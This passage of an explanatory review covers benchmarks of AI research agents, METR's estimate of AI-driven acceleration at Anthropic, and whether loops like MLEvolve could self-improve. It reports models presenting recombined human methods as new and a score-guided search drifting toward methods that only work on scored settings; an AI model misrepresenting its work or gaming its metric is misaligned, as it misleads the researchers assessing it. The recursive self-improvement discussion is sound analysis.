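Here n is the number of human competitors in the comparison. R&D-Agent averaged 12.15, AIDE 9.05 and ML-Master 4.53. Most individual results were 0.

The scale is harsher than it looks, because Kenia and colleagues compared the agents with at most the ten best human entries in each challenge. An agent at percentile 0 finished behind all of those entries but could still have beaten many weaker ones. But the raw scores show that the failures were real. On the stroke challenge, where 1 means the predicted outline matches the expert's perfectly and 0 means they don't overlap at all, the best human entry scored 0.79 and no agent scored above 0.04. The gap was much smaller on some other tasks. For example, R&D-Agent scored 0.70 against 0.79 at locating a ring of arteries in the brain.

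Kenia and colleagues also gave the agents the winners' reports for ten medical contests in MLE-bench. In a contest on tube placement in chest X-rays, this raised AIDE's score from 0.807 to 0.910, but ML-Master's fell from 0.880 to 0.859. The human benchmark was 0.973. The agents often couldn't carry out a strategy they were given, which is a reason to doubt that a knowledge base like MLEvolve's would be enough for specialist work.

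Kenia and colleagues did not test MLEvolve, which came out later. MLEvolve would probably do better than these three because its backbone model is newer, but ML-Master's results suggest that a medal rate may not predict how much better. ML-Master had won medals in 29.3% of the MLE-bench contests with a weaker model than GPT-5, yet it came last in these tests.

### Inventing methods that generalise

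MLS-Bench, which Lyu and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether AI can invent, whereas ReX-MLE tests engineering in an unfamiliar field. MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics and time-series forecasting. In each task, the agent tries to improve one component, such as the loss function or the optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network during training).

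Several restrictions stop an agent from raising its score by other means:

- The agent can edit only the code for that component.
- Where the component is part of a model, the model can't exceed a set size, because a bigger network may score better without any new idea.
- The code includes at least three strong human methods, so copying a known method isn't enough to win.
- Each method faces at least three settings, such as different datasets or sizes of model.

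On each measure, the worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. The score for a task is the geometric mean over its K settings:

$$S_{\text{task}}=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}S_k\right)^{1/K}$$

A method that scores 60 in two settings and 5 in the third gets about 26 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give about 42. A method that fails in one setting therefore can't make up for it in the others.

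Five language models attempted the full benchmark. They could test up to three versions of their method on each task before submitting one.

| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human methods | – | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

(The human average is below 50 because different human methods are best on different measures.)

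MLEvolve used Gemini 3.1 Pro to reach its 65.3% medal rate. In this test, the model scored nearly eight points below the best human methods overall, but slightly above them in three of the 12 areas: language models, deep learning, and optimisation and theory. Experts reviewed the submissions and found that the models mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the result as new.

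Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a longer search would close the gap, since three tests are very few compared with the hundreds of attempts MLEvolve can make. On some of the quicker tasks, they ran OpenEvolve, whose loop is similar to MLEvolve's, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave it its scores in two of the three settings. Its scores in those two settings held steady or rose, but its results in the hidden setting got worse. Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing MLEvolve's approach on research, and it suggests that a search guided by a score can drift towards methods that work only in the settings used for scoring.

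Lyu and colleagues also conclude that engineering is easier for models than invention. Their evidence comes mainly from the weaker models, which improved when told to tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way.

Stronger models have replaced all five since then, so the gap to human methods may have narrowed or closed. Newer research agents are now being tested on the benchmark too. *JANUS* (October 2026) describes one whose main test is a 30-task version.

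### Choosing experiments

Researchers have limited computing power, so they need to choose experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well language models choose experiments on eight AI development tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model and fine-tuning one. The model under test describes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the result. The model can use up to 40 hours on one H100.

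Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, and kept the best human attempt at each task. Their main measure is

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach score } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach score } s}$$

where s is the final score of whichever of the two did worse. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

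Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the computation used, have improved more steadily, without a similar acceleration. Recent models seem to be improving more in how fast they reach good results than in how good their results are.

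A medal rate can't show any of this, because it compares a finished program with the work of people who had different tools and deadlines, and it doesn't reflect how many experiments the agent wasted. In TasteVal, people and models work under the same conditions, and wasted experiments count against both.

The division of labour in TasteVal also resembles the one between MLEvolve's planner and coder. This division made almost no difference to Opus 4.8's multiplier, which was 0.84 when the model only directed the experiments and 0.80 when it also wrote the code.

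Jaffe and Sherburn found that models are still worse than the experts at judging whether a result is a real improvement or random variation. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. MLEvolve's search rules have the same weakness because they reward every new best score in a branch, however small the improvement.

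Every component of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified was already in the published literature, as was every component of the human submissions. Most people also combined known techniques, so these tasks may be too short, or too easy to improve by ordinary means, to show whether a model can invent anything.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. In a further experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made four tasks closer to real research by hiding the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Opus 5.0 usually responded by building its own test data. MLEvolve relies on the contest for its metric.

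### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Benchmarks can't show whether AI is speeding up AI research in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, addresses that question with data from inside Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on internal test results, computing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

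They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimated speed-up depends on the method. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. Including models that the public can't use also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that one estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times when it included recent internal models.

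METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't properly check the central estimate. Still, Anthropic thought an acceleration of this size might be close. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI doubles the earlier rate of progress. In a securities filing the week of METR's report, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks, based on METR's findings, that it already has.

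This estimate is far stronger evidence that AI is accelerating AI research than MLEvolve's results are, because it concerns the actual speed of a company's work. But Anthropic's staff still choose goals and review results, so the estimate doesn't show how much research AI could do alone.

### MLEvolve inside a larger research system

Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses MLEvolve in a system meant to do research. *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) describes this system, which is designed for long scientific projects and has three basic abilities: deep research, solution refinement, and long-term memory. MLEvolve is the optimisation module, which writes and improves the code. The laboratory therefore uses MLEvolve for the engineering and leaves the search for ideas to other parts of the system.

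The paper on InternAgent 1.5 reports strong results in discovering algorithms and in making discoveries from scientific experiments. These results are for the whole system, so a good result could come as much from its reading of the literature as from MLEvolve's search.

Other Chinese groups are building similar systems, such as ML-Master 2.0 and the agents from Huawei and Baidu. In April 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory also published a system for training models automatically, a task closer to building AI than a Kaggle contest is.

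### Could the loop improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds better AI still. MLEvolve might seem to be a step towards it because MLEvolve automates machine learning engineering, which is how language models are made, and a better language model would probably make MLEvolve better at that work.

MLEvolve doesn't currently close this loop. It produces bird-call classifiers and arrangements of circles, which don't improve its next run. Its backbone model and search code stay the same.

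One could reply that MLEvolve's method is not specific to birds. It searches for the program that scores best on a task, and that task could be training a language model or improving MLEvolve's own code.

Google DeepMind did something like this with AlphaEvolve in 2025. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, a family of language models, and Novikov and colleagues used it to make an operation in Gemini's training 23% faster on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. So a loop of this kind has already helped to build the language model for its own successor, but the help was small and arrived only with the next model. If a 1% gain led to another half as large, and so on, the total would never exceed 2%, so runaway improvement would need later gains that don't shrink in this way.

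Running MLEvolve on its own search code would be possible but would take a lot of compute. Testing one new version on the 22 low-complexity contests takes 264 GPU hours, at 12 hours per contest. Testing 500 versions, MLEvolve's limit on attempts, would take 132,000 GPU hours. That is 15 years on a single GPU, but a company with 1,000 GPUs could finish in less than six days. MLEvolve's ablations show that a single test of each version would also be too noisy to detect small improvements.

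Training a leading language model is a harder target, because training hundreds of them to find the best would cost too much. Researchers instead try ideas on small models and judge which ideas will still work on large ones. Lyu and colleagues tested this skill on five tasks in language model pretraining. Agents normally got three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters, but in this test they could use the computation from two of those runs for smaller models or shorter training. Scores generally fell, and only GPT-5.4 did better with this option.

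TasteVal suggests that newer models are much better at planning experiments, at least on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into an existing forecasting model to see what would follow if it also held in leading companies. This raised the model's probability that better choice of experiments alone could sustain runaway progress from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation and say it isn't a forecast.

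Cotra similarly argues from METR's findings that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on what might slow it down, such as a shortage of computing power or good ideas. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.
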